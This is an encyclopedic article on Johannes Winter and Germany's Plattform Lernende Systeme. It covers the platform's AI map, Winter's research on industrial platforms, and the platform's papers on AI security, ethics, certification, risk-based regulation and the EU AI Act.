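# Johannes Winter and Plattform Lernende Systeme on AI policy in Germany

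## Johannes Winter's career, the platform he ran and the map of German AI

Johannes Winter is a German economic geographer who ran the managing office of Plattform Lernende Systeme ("platform for learning systems"), Germany's national network of experts on artificial intelligence, from May 2017 to August 2022. Germany's research ministry founded the platform in 2017 at the suggestion of acatech, the National Academy of Science and Engineering, which advises government and the public on technology. Its members, about 200 volunteers from research, business and civil society, write papers on how Germany should develop and use AI.

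The platform has no power to make rules. It has influence on German AI policy because the federal research minister co-chairs it and because it was already at work when the government adopted its national AI strategy in November 2018. Its members later published papers on the security, certification and risks of AI systems while the European Union was preparing its AI Act, the regulation that sets duties for AI by level of risk.

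### Career

Winter trained as an economic geographer before working on AI. According to the biographical note in his *Business Model Innovation in the German Industry* (2023), he was born in Hanover in 1977, studied economics, politics and geography at Osnabrück, Göttingen and Cantabria in Spain, and received a diploma in human geography from Göttingen in 2004. He then worked as a research assistant at the University of Cologne and received his doctorate in economic geography there in 2008. His official L3S Research Center biography, *Dr. Johannes Winter*, gives the title of his thesis as "Industrial upgrading in the automotive industry". In economic geography, upgrading means that a factory or region moves towards more demanding and more valuable work.

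Winter joined acatech in 2008 as a scientific officer and personal adviser to its president. He worked for Henning Kagermann, a former chief executive of the software company SAP and a leading promoter of "Industrie 4.0", the German term for linking machines, products and suppliers through the internet. Winter took over acatech's technology department in 2015 and kept that post when he became founding head of the platform's office in 2017. He left both posts in August 2022 and moved to the L3S Research Center, a joint institute of the universities of Hanover and Braunschweig that works on AI and digital transformation.

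At L3S he is chief strategy officer, deputy managing director and a member of the extended board. He was still there in July 2026, when L3S Research Center's *L3S-Forscher bringen ihre Expertise in EU-Strategiebericht ein* (2026) reported that he had contributed as an expert to a European Commission study on digital investment after 2027. AI Grid's undated interview *Strategies for the future* also introduces him as managing director of CAIMed, Lower Saxony's centre for AI in medicine. According to the interview, he led the platform for six years, but by L3S's dates it was a little over five.

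### How the platform works

Plattform Lernende Systeme is named after learning systems. Its statement of aims, *Selbstverständnis und Ziele der Plattform*, defines these as machines, robots and software that carry out abstractly described tasks by learning from data, without anyone programming each step. To build a system that recognizes stop signs, for example, developers give it many pictures of road signs, and a training procedure adjusts its internal model until it sorts new pictures correctly. The definition excludes older expert systems, whose rules people wrote by hand, although computer scientists count those as AI too.

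Plattform Lernende Systeme's 2020 progress report, *Designing Artificial Intelligence for the benefit of society*, adds that these systems can keep learning while in operation. This complicates approval, because a system inspected in March may behave differently in June. The report also classes every AI system feasible at the time as "weak AI", able to solve problems only in a limited context such as speech or image recognition. Much of the platform's early work concerns systems of this kind.

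A steering committee under the research minister and the president of acatech decides on the platform's strategy and subjects. The people in the two chairs have changed with their offices. Anja Karliczek and Dieter Spath held them in May 2018, and Dorothee Bär and Claudia Eckert in 2025. Below the committee, seven working groups do the substantive work. Four deal with matters that concern every application:

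- technology and data science
- work, qualification and human-machine interaction
- IT security, privacy, law and ethics
- business models

The other three deal with mobility, with health and care, and with "hostile-to-life environments" such as the deep sea, outer space and contaminated sites.

A white paper begins in one of these groups. The group's members discuss the opportunities and obstacles in their field and the conditions for using AI responsibly, then write recommendations, a guideline, a scenario or a roadmap under their own names. A paper on what health workers expect from AI, for instance, is credited to experts from the platform's health group.

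Winter's office, housed at acatech, coordinated all this and dealt with companies, politicians and the press. Plattform Lernende Systeme's flyer *Künstliche Intelligenz zum Wohl der Gesellschaft gestalten* (May 2018) lists him as its contact. It is unclear from the flyer whether the office also drafted papers, but a member of its staff did edit the platform's third progress report, *PLS Fortschrittsbericht 2024 2025*. An office of this kind probably has some influence over timing and emphasis. But the positions belong to the working groups, and it would be a mistake to read the papers of 2017 to 2022 as Winter's opinions.

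The platform calls itself an "independent broker" (*unabhängiger Makler*) between different perspectives, but the same list of aims includes making Germany a leading supplier of learning systems. The two are hard to reconcile, because a body charged with promoting German suppliers has a stake in the outcome when it mediates between a carmaker and a consumer group, and a broker should have none. By January 2023 the wording had softened slightly, and the aim was for Germany to become a leading provider of "trustworthy AI".

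The platform's funding and membership both raise doubts about its independence. The research ministry funds it as a project, which Winter dates from September 2017 to December 2025. The ministry also co-chairs the committee that chooses the subjects of the platform's advice, and is one of the bodies most likely to receive that advice. acatech's *Lernende Systeme* lists the twelve members of this steering committee from Karliczek's time as minister. Seven came from companies, including Bosch, Continental, Infineon and Accenture. Three came from the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) and the University of Tübingen, and the other two were the chairs. No trade union or consumer organisation had a seat, though people from civil society do sit in the working groups. Reinhard Ploss, listed for the chipmaker Infineon, was co-chairing the platform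 by January 2023 as president of acatech.

The platform's structure is more likely to affect which questions it asks than to distort its answers, and none of this is evidence that anyone distorted a recommendation. It will tend to ask how to make AI trustworthy enough for people to adopt, and less often whether Germany should do without some uses of it altogether. Its mix of lawyers, ethicists, engineers and managers also has to argue out points that a trade association could skip. No single company or discipline decides, which gives the platform a useful degree of independence, but it is still far from independent of government and industry.

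### The AI map and the AI monitoring

The platform's most visible product from Winter's years is the AI map (*KI-Landkarte*), a public website that shows where AI research institutions and AI applications are located in Germany. In May 2019, it listed about 90 research institutions and more than 500 applications, according to Plattform Lernende Systeme's *KI-Forschung in Deutschland* (2019). The institutions ranged from DFKI, founded in 1988, to the new AI competence centres that the ministry was funding under the national strategy.

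Visitors can filter the applications by industry, region, field of use, AI technology and the business activity they support. Someone looking for a research partner can search the institutions by subject, such as robotics or language processing, and also find those that study the social effects of AI. Karl-Heinz Streibich, then president of acatech, described the purpose as technology transfer, because a company has to know who works on a problem before it can contact them.

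Companies, institutes and universities that develop or use AI systems propose most of the map's entries through an online questionnaire. The platform has also put together themed selections. Plattform Lernende Systeme's *KI für eine nachhaltige Gesellschaft* (2020) announced one on sustainability, which included wind farms that adjust to changing weather and load, remote-controlled robots that reduce pesticide use, and software that helps bakeries forecast the day's sales so that they throw away less bread. According to Winter, the map listed more than 1,200 examples by 2023.

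The number of applications on the map more than doubled in under four years, but some of the growth must come from more firms hearing of the map and registering. Firms have a reason to register if they want publicity, and a reason not to if they regard their use of AI as a trade secret. The map also includes systems still on trial in development projects, so 1,200 entries do not mean 1,200 working products. Nor does it show entries as a share of all firms, so a region with fifty entries may have an active AI industry or just a business development office that encourages firms to register. The map is good evidence that a certain kind of application exists in Germany, and a practical way to find whoever built it, but ministers cannot use it to work out what share of German firms use AI or whether that AI is any good.

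The platform added a second tool for such questions on 9 January 2023, a few months after Winter had left. Plattform Lernende Systeme's *AI in Germany* (2023) introduced this AI monitoring, which uses twelve indicators for research, skills and the transfer of research into use. The monitoring draws on the platform's own enquiries and on figures from research institutes and public bodies, and compares Germany with other countries where the data allow.

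| Area | Findings in January 2023 |
|---|---|
| Research | Sixth place worldwide in scientific AI publications; six publicly funded competence centres; 100 additional professorships under the national strategy |
| Skills | A wide range of degree programmes with AI content, in varying depth |
| Transfer | Almost 100 transfer centres, mainly for small and medium-sized firms |
| Business use | Continuing reluctance to adopt AI; AI patent applications and start-ups low or declining by international comparison |

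Most of the strong entries in the table are things the state can pay for, such as chairs, centres and courses, while the weak ones depend on companies. The indicators don't show why German firms held back, and a count of transfer centres measures effort rather than success. Still, the pattern is a useful corrective to the map, which can only show German AI growing.

### Winter's argument about competitiveness

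Winter himself has written about the gap between good research and hesitant business. He and Kagermann set out the idea of a "second wave" of digitalisation in a 2018 book chapter. Winter developed it for economic geographers in *The evolutionary and disruptive potential of Industrie 4.0* (2020), which he wrote while running the platform's office. He drew on 160 interviews with executives and experts in six countries (China, Germany, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States), conducted between September 2015 and December 2018.

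In this account, the first wave ended with the dot-com crash of 2000, though many of its ideas were sound. Vending machines that ordered their own supplies were already running when the bubble burst. Sensors, computing and connections have since become so cheap that a manufacturer can put them into almost any product and go on collecting data after the product has left the factory. Machine learning then turns the data into something a customer will pay for, such as a warning that a part is about to fail. Kagermann, writing alone in *Künstliche Intelligenz gestalten*, concluded that Germany must also lead in AI if it wants to make use of the second wave.

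Germany depends heavily on selling machines, and it risks losing the sale of related services to platform operators. Traditional industry works in what Winter calls one-sided markets, where a firm buys materials, adds value in several stages and sells the result. A platform market has at least two groups of customers, and the operator's main business is to bring them together. In an app store, the standard example, more phone users attract more developers, whose apps attract more users. Economists call this a network effect. Past a certain size, this growth sustains itself, and because another copy of a piece of software costs almost nothing, the operator can expand across borders very quickly. A carmaker that becomes one supplier among many on someone else's platform may lose direct contact with its customers, and with it much of its power in the value chain.

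In consumer markets this tends to leave one or two dominant companies. In the 2023 article Winter argues that "winner takes all" is less inevitable when businesses sell to businesses, because industrial products are complex and demand specialist knowledge. He makes the point in a single sentence, but examples can illustrate the likely reasoning. One search engine can serve a baker and a dentist equally well, but vibration data from a milling machine are hard to interpret without knowing the machine, and that knowledge doesn't help with a hospital scanner. Large companies therefore gain less from their scale, which leaves room for specialists.

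Winter submitted the article in April 2021, while he was at the platform, and the journal accepted it in January 2023, when he was at L3S. It is based on semi-structured interviews with German executives and experts between September 2015 and March 2020, which Winter transcribed and sorted using a standard method of content analysis. He does not say how many interviews there were. He also uses three case studies that the platform had compiled with partners from industry and research.

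The railway case is the simplest to follow. A rail network runs for thousands of kilometres, nobody can inspect all of it all the time, and a failure is expensive and makes passengers late. The solution, from the German start-up incontext technologies, works like this:

1. Small connected devices on ordinary passenger coaches and freight wagons record vibrations and GPS positions as the trains run.
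2. Software places the measurements on a digital twin, a virtual model of the route.
3. The software compares them with historical data, detects and classifies defects in the track, and reports them to the maintenance team.
4. The operator watches small defects before they become dangerous, sends crews where the need is greatest, and can check afterwards whether a repair has worked.

During a pandemic, when only emergency crews are available, the operator still has an overview of the whole network. Winter considers this a new business model because customers are promised higher punctuality and availability rather than repairs after a breakdown.

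The railway case is a clear illustration but weak evidence. Winter does not report the rate of detected defects or false alarms, any change in punctuality, or any savings, so a reader cannot tell whether the system pays for itself. The case also has little bearing on the argument about platforms, because a start-up that supplies a monitoring service to a railway is still selling in a one-sided market, even if it has better data.

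The second case comes closer to showing that industrial markets have room for several winners, but it still falls short. Factories usually run machines from several makers, each with its own closed software platform, and data do not flow between them. Adamos, a joint venture from the machine-building industry, runs an app store that works across manufacturers. No technology giant controls it, and the factory that operates the machines keeps control of its data. But if the store succeeds, network effects will draw in machine builders and developers just as they would with a closed store, and the industry may end up with one dominant platform, though under friendlier ownership.

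In the third case, an SAP network for coordinating construction projects, the difficulty is starting a platform. Data from building sites lack common standards, margins are tight, and the firms involved are reluctant to cooperate openly. This suggests that, besides specialist knowledge, reluctance to share may keep industrial platforms small, because network effects depend on participants who share.

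Winter warns that his findings may not carry over to other companies, industries or countries. All three cases are also success stories, and studying firms that tried and failed might have taught more. His claim about industrial platforms is best taken as a plausible conjecture. In his last month at acatech, he published a more general survey with Frey and Biehler, *Towards the Next Decade of Industrie 4.0* (2022), which found that large German companies had moved faster than small and medium-sized ones.

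### What Winter said on policy in his own name

It is hard to find interviews, talks or guest articles from before August 2022 in which Winter took a position on AI policy. The closest are passages in the 2020 article, which concern competition and data protection more than AI itself.

Winter argues there that competition authorities may act too late if they rely on turnover thresholds, which trigger scrutiny only once a company's sales pass a certain level. Many consumer platforms pursue users first and revenue later, so one can approach a monopoly while its sales are still modest. He is more cautious about requiring platforms to let users take their data elsewhere or to make their services work with those of rivals. Such duties can free customers who are locked in, but in a young market they can also make it harder for platforms to differ from one another and compete.

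He also points to a gap in the EU's data protection law. People have a right to take their personal data with them when they change provider, but the EU's advisory group on the law held that this right does not cover what a company has inferred from their behaviour, such as a profile for recommendations. For a service that runs on machine learning, the inferred profile may be the most valuable part. He says less about automated decisions. He notes an ongoing debate about transparency and accountability, and says that pricing by age, sex or place of residence raises consumer protection questions, but he does not propose a rule. The platform's working groups produced the detailed proposals from these years on the security and certification of AI systems.

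## Security, ethics and certification, 2019 to 2020

The platform's working group on IT security, privacy, law and ethics published the first of these proposals, on the security of AI systems, in April 2019. Buyers, patients and job applicants usually have no way to check whether an AI system deserves trust, so in 2020 members of the group proposed that independent experts do it, at least where a mistake could cause serious harm.

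### AI as defence, weapon and target

In *Künstliche Intelligenz und IT-Sicherheit* (2019), Müller-Quade and seven co-authors from universities, industry and Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) describe how AI can help defenders, help attackers and become a target itself.

Companies already used AI for defence. A conventional detection system compares network activity with a database of known attacks, so it misses new ones, and staff have to keep the database up to date. A learning system can build a model of normal traffic and report whatever departs from it. It can also sort warnings by urgency, which matters when the BSI alone sent about 16 million warning emails in 2018. But it cannot tell whether abnormal activity is malicious. Someone who downloads a thousand files at midnight may be stealing them or meeting a deadline. An analyst still has to decide, and the paper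 warns that analysts may come to trust the machine blindly in complex situations.

Attackers can use the same methods. They can train a program on known software flaws to find new ones faster, or have it read public vulnerability reports and look for websites where the flaws remain unfixed. They can also buy security products and practise against them until an attack gets through. The authors thought that honest developers were still ahead and that nobody should exaggerate the threat, a view that was reasonable in 2019 but is now out of date.

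The most unusual part of the paper concerns attacks on the AI system itself:

- **During use:** researchers put stickers on a stop sign, and a vehicle's recognition system no longer identified it.
- **During training:** an attacker slips manipulated examples into the data, so that a car, for instance, steers wrongly in one particular situation.
- **Against privacy:** carefully chosen queries to a system that recommends drug doses can reveal genetic traits of the patients in its training data.

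A firewall cannot stop the attacker with the stickers, who never has to break into a computer. The paper therefore recommends a technical fallback in case a system fails or is attacked, and tests with deliberately unusual inputs.

Their advice for smaller firms is more modest. In a survey they cite, two thirds of small and medium-sized firms considered IT security highly important, but only 20 percent had ever carried out a security analysis. The firms lacked time, money and qualified staff, and found the available advice confusing. The authors suggest that large companies buy and run AI detection systems themselves, while small ones pay for them as a service. They also want public competence centres to offer training, advice and a guide to available help. A service solves the staffing problem, but they give no prices and propose no subsidy for firms that lack money.

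They also point out that buyers of smart-home devices do not learn how secure the AI components are or how long the maker will supply updates. The government's cybersecurity strategy had already proposed certificates and quality labels to address this.

### From ethical values to a developer's tasks

Many of the platform's certification criteria came from a guide to ethics. *Ethik-Briefing* (Heesen, 2020) starts from three values: self-determination, justice and the protection of privacy. Jessica Heesen, of the University of Tübingen, later co-led the work on certification. The guide assumes that a system obeys the law, is technically robust and causes either no harm or only a small harm justified by a larger benefit.

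The guide then derives specific requirements from each value. Self-determination requires that people know when they are dealing with AI and can understand its results. It also requires a choice of products, because a monopoly leaves customers dependent. Justice requires equal treatment and fair access to the benefits of AI, which in turn require someone to be accountable for the system. Privacy requires developers to collect little data and to build protection into the design. The guide does not rank the values, and says that one may have to give way to another, as when measures against an epidemic restrict individual freedom so that everyone has equal health care.

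One of the guide's own examples is recruitment software that a large company uses to sort applications. The developers trained it on the people the company had successfully hired over ten years, most of whom were men, and it learned to mark women down. The personnel managers did not know. A developer who followed the guide would:

1. record and disclose where the training data came from
2. remove variables such as sex, or use data in which women are adequately represented
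3. look for new grounds of discrimination that the learning process itself creates
4. make fairness a goal of the training alongside efficiency
5. make the results explainable, and leave the final decision to a person
6. keep records so that others can trace a decision later

The third step matters because deleting the entry for sex may achieve little, since membership of a women's football club can reveal the same information. Deleting it can even make the bias harder to find, because the developer needs to know who the women are to see whether they score lower. The guide lists both options in the second step without recommending either, but representative data are usually the better start.

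The guide is weakest in its advice to people assessed by AI systems. It advises them to avoid discriminatory systems and to withhold data that could lead to discrimination. Heesen recognises that going without a technology has disadvantages, and says people therefore need a variety of products to choose from. But job applicants do not choose an employer's software. The guide's recommendations to politicians would help applicants more. acatech's press release on the guide, *Develop and apply AI responsibly*, lists standards for certifying and auditing AI, and a way for affected people to appeal.

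### When to certify

Certification means that an independent body confirms, usually for a limited time, that something meets set standards. A maker's own declaration or a customer's check does not count as certification.

The platform published two papers titled *Zertifizierung von KI-Systemen* in 2020. In the first, a short discussion paper from April, Heesen (2020) explains why existing procedures fit AI badly. AI systems draw on statistical correlations and can be wrong, how they reach a result is often unclear, and some keep changing in use. Even if developers freeze a system, the world around it may change. Heesen calls certification a possible key to wider use of AI but "kein Allheilmittel" (no cure-all), and leaves open which systems need it and what examiners should look for.

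Winter did not write either paper, but his office contributed to the first. The University of Tübingen's *Certification of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) lists six authors, including Stephanie Dachsberger and Maximilian Hösl, whom the second paper identifies as members of the office's staff. The April paper states that it gives its authors' opinion, not the platform's.

The second paper, a white paper from November, takes up the open questions. Heesen, Müller-Quade and Wrobel, in *Zertifizierung von KI-Systemen*, led a group of twenty that included people from Bosch, SAP and Deutsche Telekom and one from the German Trade Union Confederation. They tie certification to criticality, the potential danger of a system in a particular use. A robot vacuum cleaner acts on its own and is mostly harmless, but it becomes more critical if it sends data about the home to its maker. Their examples form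 a ladder:

| Use of AI | Proposed check |
|---|---|
| Spam filter, plagiarism detection | None required; the maker may volunteer for one |
| Allocation of university places | Compulsory certification |
| Credit scoring by a company with great market power | Compulsory certification by a state body |
| Self-driving cars on public roads | Official approval against legal requirements |
| Remote biometric identification | Possible restriction or ban |

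Between the first two rungs, the state could require makers to set rules for themselves or let their customers check the product. The state would judge criticality where certification is compulsory, and companies would judge it where certification is voluntary. The authors leave the thresholds between rungs to further research and public debate, although these thresholds determine how many companies have to pay for a test.

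### Who should test

Heesen and colleagues prefer to build on existing institutions. Germany's national accreditation body would license the examiners. TÜV, a group of technical inspection companies, could test functional safety. The BSI and its recognised laboratories could test IT security, and data protection authorities could cover privacy.

The standards, specialists and tools needed for certification were largely missing in 2020. Nobody can read terabytes of program code by hand, so examiners need software to help them. For robots and other autonomous systems, they also need virtual or physical test sites to see how the system behaves in a given situation. Some research institutes already had such sites, and the authors want them to help develop tools and train examiners.

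They describe two certification systems already in use. In Germany, the maker of an IT security product applies to the BSI and hires a recognised laboratory, a Fraunhofer team monitors the laboratory's work on the BSI's behalf, and the BSI issues the certificate. In 2018, Malta set up an authority that offers voluntary certification for AI. Its licensed auditors check whether a system does what the maker's description promises and whether a person can step in if it malfunctions.

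Five of the twenty authors worked at Fraunhofer institutes, which stood to gain from a larger role in testing. That is a reason to read the proposal carefully but not to dismiss it, because these five also knew more about testing than most.

Examiners could certify the product (the algorithm, its data and its effects) or the process by which a company develops, introduces and maintains it. The paper recommends certifying the product alone or a mixture of both. It rejects certificates for whole manufacturers as impractical and says that certifying individual developers would probably not be worth the cost.

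### The criteria in a hospital

Suppose a hospital wants software that marks suspected tumours on scans. Some medical products need official approval anyway, and the platform's separate paper on medical AI, which the science news service idw (2020) reported, called for independent bodies to certify such systems. The annex to the November paper defines six minimum criteria, which an examiner might apply like this:

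| Minimum criterion | Questions about the tumour software |
|---|---|
| Transparency and responsibility | Can the radiologist see why it marked this spot? Who answers for a missed tumour? |
| Safety and reliability | Does the maker state how accurate it is? Can staff stop it safely? |
| No unintended side effects | Do doctors stop looking closely at areas it leaves unmarked? |
| Justice | Does it work as well for women as for men? |
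| Privacy | Did the developers train it on anonymised scans where possible? |
| Self-determination | Does the patient know that AI is involved, and does a doctor decide? |

Four further criteria are voluntary, and meeting them would earn a system a kind of "certification plus". They cover open interfaces to other systems, ease of use and good working conditions, sustainability, and labelling and limiting what the system can do. Labelling and limiting should be among the minimum criteria. If the developers trained the software only on data from adults, staff on a children's ward need to know, so the maker should have to disclose it.

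Some of the questions have measurable answers. One question about justice is whether predictions are "well calibrated", meaning that predicted probabilities match how often the outcomes occur. If the software gives each of 200 women a 10 percent chance of having a tumour, about 20 of them should have one, and the same should hold for 200 men. But a system can pass this test for both sexes and still miss a larger share of the tumours in women than in men. Another question is simply whether the system acts justly, which leaves the examiner to choose a measure. Beining (2020), writing from outside the platform, described the same difficulty in *Vertrauenswürdige KI durch Standards?*, because AI gives probable rather than fixed results and its effects on society depend on where people use it.

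A footnote weakens the first criterion. To protect trade secrets, a maker may disclose that it uses AI without disclosing how the system works. The paper calls for each exception to be justified, but in a hospital this exception could leave the radiologist without an explanation.

### Trust without overregulation

The central claim of both papers is that certification can build trust in AI, and so bring it into use, without holding back innovation. The April paper's reasoning is plausible. Most users cannot judge an AI system, so they rely on experts who test it against clear criteria and have a reputation to lose. But neither paper offers evidence that people trust certified AI more. The ethics guide cites a survey by the TÜV association in which almost 60 percent of respondents would turn down a smart home with AI. This shows distrust, but not that a certificate would remove it. The association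 has a commercial interest in certification, because its members sell testing. Certification could also create too much trust if, for example, doctors checked certified systems less carefully.

The argument against overregulation depends on the ladder, which exempts most everyday systems. This is sensible, but the ladder has no thresholds, so nobody can tell whether it would burden a few companies or thousands.

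Systems that keep learning are the hardest to certify. Heesen and colleagues propose regular retesting, like the periodic roadworthiness test for cars, with longer intervals for systems that cause no trouble. Examiners could keep a frozen copy of the certified version and compare it with the current one. In the hospital, running both on the same scans would show whether the software has changed, but examiners would also need confirmed diagnoses to know whether it has got better or worse.

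In acatech's *Certification of AI*, Müller-Quade says that companies sometimes don't improve IT systems because a new certificate costs too much. He wants a certificate that stays valid regardless of technical progress, which is hard to reconcile with regular retesting. Certifying the development process helps, since the process can stay the same while the product changes, but a good process does not guarantee that the current version is safe.

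The paper acknowledges that the cost of testing could keep start-ups and small firms out of the market, but it gives no estimates. It suggests lighter tests for less critical uses, and retesting only the parts that a company has replaced, such as a car's lane-keeping assistant. For some retests, the maker's own benchmarks might be enough, which would save money but make the tests less independent. The paper also calls for the state to help fund test sites and pilot tests. A start-up whose only product is tumour software would gain little from the lighter tests, because the depth of a test depends on the danger of the use and not on the size of the firm.

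Weak quality seals are a further risk, since anyone can invent one. The authors consider the criteria for the German AI Association's existing seal a useful start but too thin. They want few seals, valid across Europe, with legal penalties for misuse. But they also encourage companies to agree on voluntary seals for non-critical uses, and they don't say who would limit the number.

### From test catalogue to test laboratories

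"Zertifizierte KI" ("certified AI"), a project in North Rhine-Westphalia under the Fraunhofer institute IAIS, continues these ideas most directly, though it did not grow out of the platform's papers. The April paper already lists it as a five-year programme, and the November paper draws on an IAIS guide from 2019. Stefan Wrobel of IAIS co-led the November paper, and Maximilian Poretschkin, who co-wrote both papers, now heads the institute's department for AI assurance.

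The project held its closing event on 7 December 2026. According to idw's release on the event, *KI-Qualität made in NRW* (2026), the partners produced test criteria, a test platform and prototype tools, and tried them out with companies from several industries. IAIS first published its test catalogue in 2021, and readers have downloaded it more than 7,000 times. A new edition links the criteria to the AI Act.

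The catalogue has six dimensions: reliability, fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, security, and data protection. They closely match the platform's minimum criteria, but there is no separate dimension for unintended side effects on people and the environment, which is probably the hardest criterion to test in a laboratory.

In 2020 the programme aimed to establish test facilities across Germany. Six years later the partners describe their results as the foundation for future test laboratories, so the criteria are much further developed than the institutions that would apply them. Poretschkin adds that AI systems now plan and act on their own, which creates new problems for examiners.

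## Risk-based regulation and protection against misuse, 2021 to 2022

The platform's 2020 certification paper proposed stricter checks for more dangerous uses of AI, but did not define the boundaries between risk levels. On 21 April 2021 the European Commission proposed a law based on the same idea, which later became the AI Act. Members of two working groups responded that November with a white paper on how to judge the danger of an AI system. A paper on deliberate misuse followed in March 2022. Winter ran the platform's office when both papers were published, but experts from the working groups wrote them.

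### The Commission's proposal

The proposal divided AI systems into four levels of risk:

| Risk | Consequence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Ban | Social scoring, in which the state rates citizens by their behaviour |
| High | Requirements to meet before the system goes on the market | Software that selects job applicants |
| Low | Duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI | Customer service chatbot |
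| Minimal | None | Maintenance software for industrial machines |

A system could count as high-risk in three ways:

1. It is a product, or a safety component of one, that EU product law already requires an outside body to assess.
2. It is on a list of critical systems. The list covers remote biometric identification, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and the courts and democratic processes.
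3. It works in one of these areas and threatens health, safety or fundamental rights at least as seriously, and with at least as high a probability, as the systems on the list.

The Commission proposed criteria for comparing a new system with the list, such as the number of users, the severity of the harm, how much people depend on the result and whether anyone can reverse it.

### How the platform would judge danger

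*Kritikalität von KI-Systemen in ihren jeweiligen Anwendungskontexten*, by Heesen, Müller-Quade, Wrobel and co-authors, supports this approach but calls for refining it. The paper uses the term "criticality" for what the Commission calls risk. The idea is older than both documents. Katharina Zweig and Tobias Krafft had proposed five classes of regulation for decision-making software in 2019, and Germany's Data Ethics Commission built on their model the same year. The resemblance between the Commission's proposal and the platform's 2020 paper is therefore not evidence that one influenced the other.

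The paper defines AI more narrowly than the Commission did, covering only learning systems, and especially software that makes decisions with a model trained on data. This keeps the paper focused but would be a poor boundary for a law, because a bank's hand-written rules can refuse someone a loan just as unfairly as a trained model can. Zweig and Krafft covered both hand-written rules and trained models.

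The paper assesses each use on two dimensions: the possible harm to life and other legally protected goods, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination, and the room for action left to the individual. It keeps the Commission's criteria and adds its own:

| Dimension | Commission's criteria include | Platform's additions |
|---|---|---|
| Possible harm | Severity, number of people harmed, number of users | How often people use the system, how long a danger lasts, how easily users can stop it |
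| Room for action | Dependence, vulnerability, reversibility, legal remedies | Ability to opt out or change settings, ability to make an informed choice, choice of providers |

Possible harm depends on both severity and likelihood. Nobody knows in advance how often most AI systems will fail, so the authors estimate likelihood from how widely a system is used, reasoning that more use creates more occasions for harm. They also consider connections between systems. If one system passes a wrong result to ten others, all of them may decide wrongly, and a single user can do little to stop it.

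Room for action depends on what people can do in practice. An opt-out is of little use if users don't understand the system well enough to decide whether to opt out. A legal duty to use a system leaves people as little choice as a monopoly does. Outcomes also differ in how reversible they are, from a wrong online order that a customer can send back to a fatal car accident.

Criticality rises as the possible harm grows and the room for action shrinks. The need for regulation rises with it, up to a ban. The paper gives no formula and describes only the clear cases, in which the possible harm is great and the room for action is small, or the reverse. It does not explain how to weigh mixed cases, such as a lane-keeping assistant that a driver can switch off but whose failure can still kill. Regulators would need a rule for such cases, because many safety systems have an off switch.

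### The same software in different hands

The press release on the paper, acatech's *AI regulation* (2021), illustrates the method with two pairs of examples. One pair concerns share trading. The owner can ignore software that only recommends a sale, but if the software sells automatically, the owner may find out too late to buy the shares back at the same price. The same money is at risk in both cases, but the automatic version is more critical because the owner has less room to act. The white paper itself mentions high-frequency trading, where software acts too fast for anyone to intervene.

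In practice the difference may be smaller than it looks, because an owner who does not understand the recommendations may follow them all. Informed choice is a useful criterion here because it is met only if the owner is really deciding.

The other pair comes from Heesen. Software that detects hate speech may seem fairly harmless when, say, an online forum in a democracy uses it to find abusive posts, but a totalitarian state can use the same software to find and eliminate criticism. Both dimensions differ between the two uses. A forum user may lose a comment and can complain to the operator, while a dissident may lose their freedom and has no independent court to turn to.

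Both pairs support the authors' main demand, which is to assess each use in its context instead of relying on a list of areas. This takes a lot of work, because a maker cannot foresee everything customers will do with a system, so someone has to repeat the assessment when the use changes. The authors also want a new assessment whenever a company combines two systems.

### Why an assessment in advance is not enough

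The paper's subtitle calls criticality a "necessary but not sufficient" building block of trustworthy AI. One reason is that the usual tools for predicting accidents work only partly on learning systems. Werner Damm, a safety researcher at Oldenburg whom the paper interviews, explains that engineers can still trace which combinations of failures would cause an accident but cannot calculate how likely it is, because no reliable method gives the probability that a learning system will misclassify something.

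The authors therefore want further measures, set up in advance, that take effect during and after use. These include monitoring, quick and simple complaints procedures, and ways for people to check and control how a system uses their data. The authors do not want to rely on such remedies alone, because people harmed by AI often lack the knowledge and resources to pursue a claim. In another of the paper's interviews, Detlef Houdeau of the chipmaker Infineon goes further and calls for an emergency off switch on every AI system, however harmless.

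Liability is the other main addition. The authors divide it by the relationship between the parties:

- **Between businesses:** contract law applies, and a supplier can transfer responsibility to the company that uses the system. There are exceptions for critical areas such as personnel decisions, medicine and energy supply.
- **Between businesses and consumers:** suppliers cannot transfer responsibility wholesale, and regulators decide according to criticality. A smart fridge, for example, should need its owner's permission to order food, ideally within a set quantity or price. In highly critical uses the manufacturer should remain responsible, unless the user is grossly negligent or commits a crime.
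- **In the public sector:** public bodies bear full responsibility for unjustified discrimination or harm, and must be able to explain their decisions at any time.

The strict rule for the public sector makes sense, because citizens usually cannot choose another tax office. The rule for businesses is less convincing. The paper says liability should depend on who can best assess, bear and remove a risk. A small firm that buys software from a large supplier can rarely do any of these, yet it may have to accept the supplier's terms.

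The paper concedes two weaknesses in the concept of criticality. It reduces a complicated situation to a simple classification, and it depends on harms that nobody can reliably foresee or measure. The paper therefore sees little scope, for now, for defining concrete levels. The certification paper, a year earlier, had not set thresholds either.

The paper includes a more basic objection from Peter Dabrock, an ethicist at Erlangen-Nuremberg and a member of the platform. He argues that if criticality depends on both what a system learns and where people use it, regulators could write very dense rules to keep up with every change, but this would hold back innovation. They could instead rely mainly on liability and consumer protection after the event, but then it is unclear what criticality contributes. He thinks an advance assessment can at best cover the technical side of a system in one field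 at one time. Treating it as a judgement on the whole system would create a false sense of security, which would mainly harm the people whose data the system uses.

This is a strong argument against a certificate that guarantees too much, but a weaker one against using criticality to set priorities. Although a rough classification cannot show that tumour software is safe, an authority can still use it to decide to examine that software before a spam filter.

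### The AI Act as adopted

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024 and kept the four levels of risk. It amended the law in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. The amended law meets some of the white paper's demands, though there is no evidence that the paper caused this.

The Act still uses a list of high-risk areas, which the authors wanted to replace with individual assessments. But it exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider has to document its risk assessment before selling the system, and authorities can ask to see it. This is a partial move towards judging each case, with the drawback that providers initially judge their own products.

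A later platform paper on medical devices, acatech's *KI-Verordnung* (2025), sets out the Act's definition of AI and the duties it imposes. The definition is still broad, but Commission guidelines exclude simple data processing and basic statistical methods. A system does not have to keep learning in use to count as AI. Providers of high-risk systems must monitor them in operation, record malfunctions and correct them, which is close to what the authors wanted. The duties also include human oversight, but not a general opt-out for the person affected, so a doctor may be able to overrule the software while the patient has no say.

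The Act does not adopt the white paper's division of liability either. It sets penalties for breaking its rules, but none of its thirteen chapters is about compensation for people who suffer harm.

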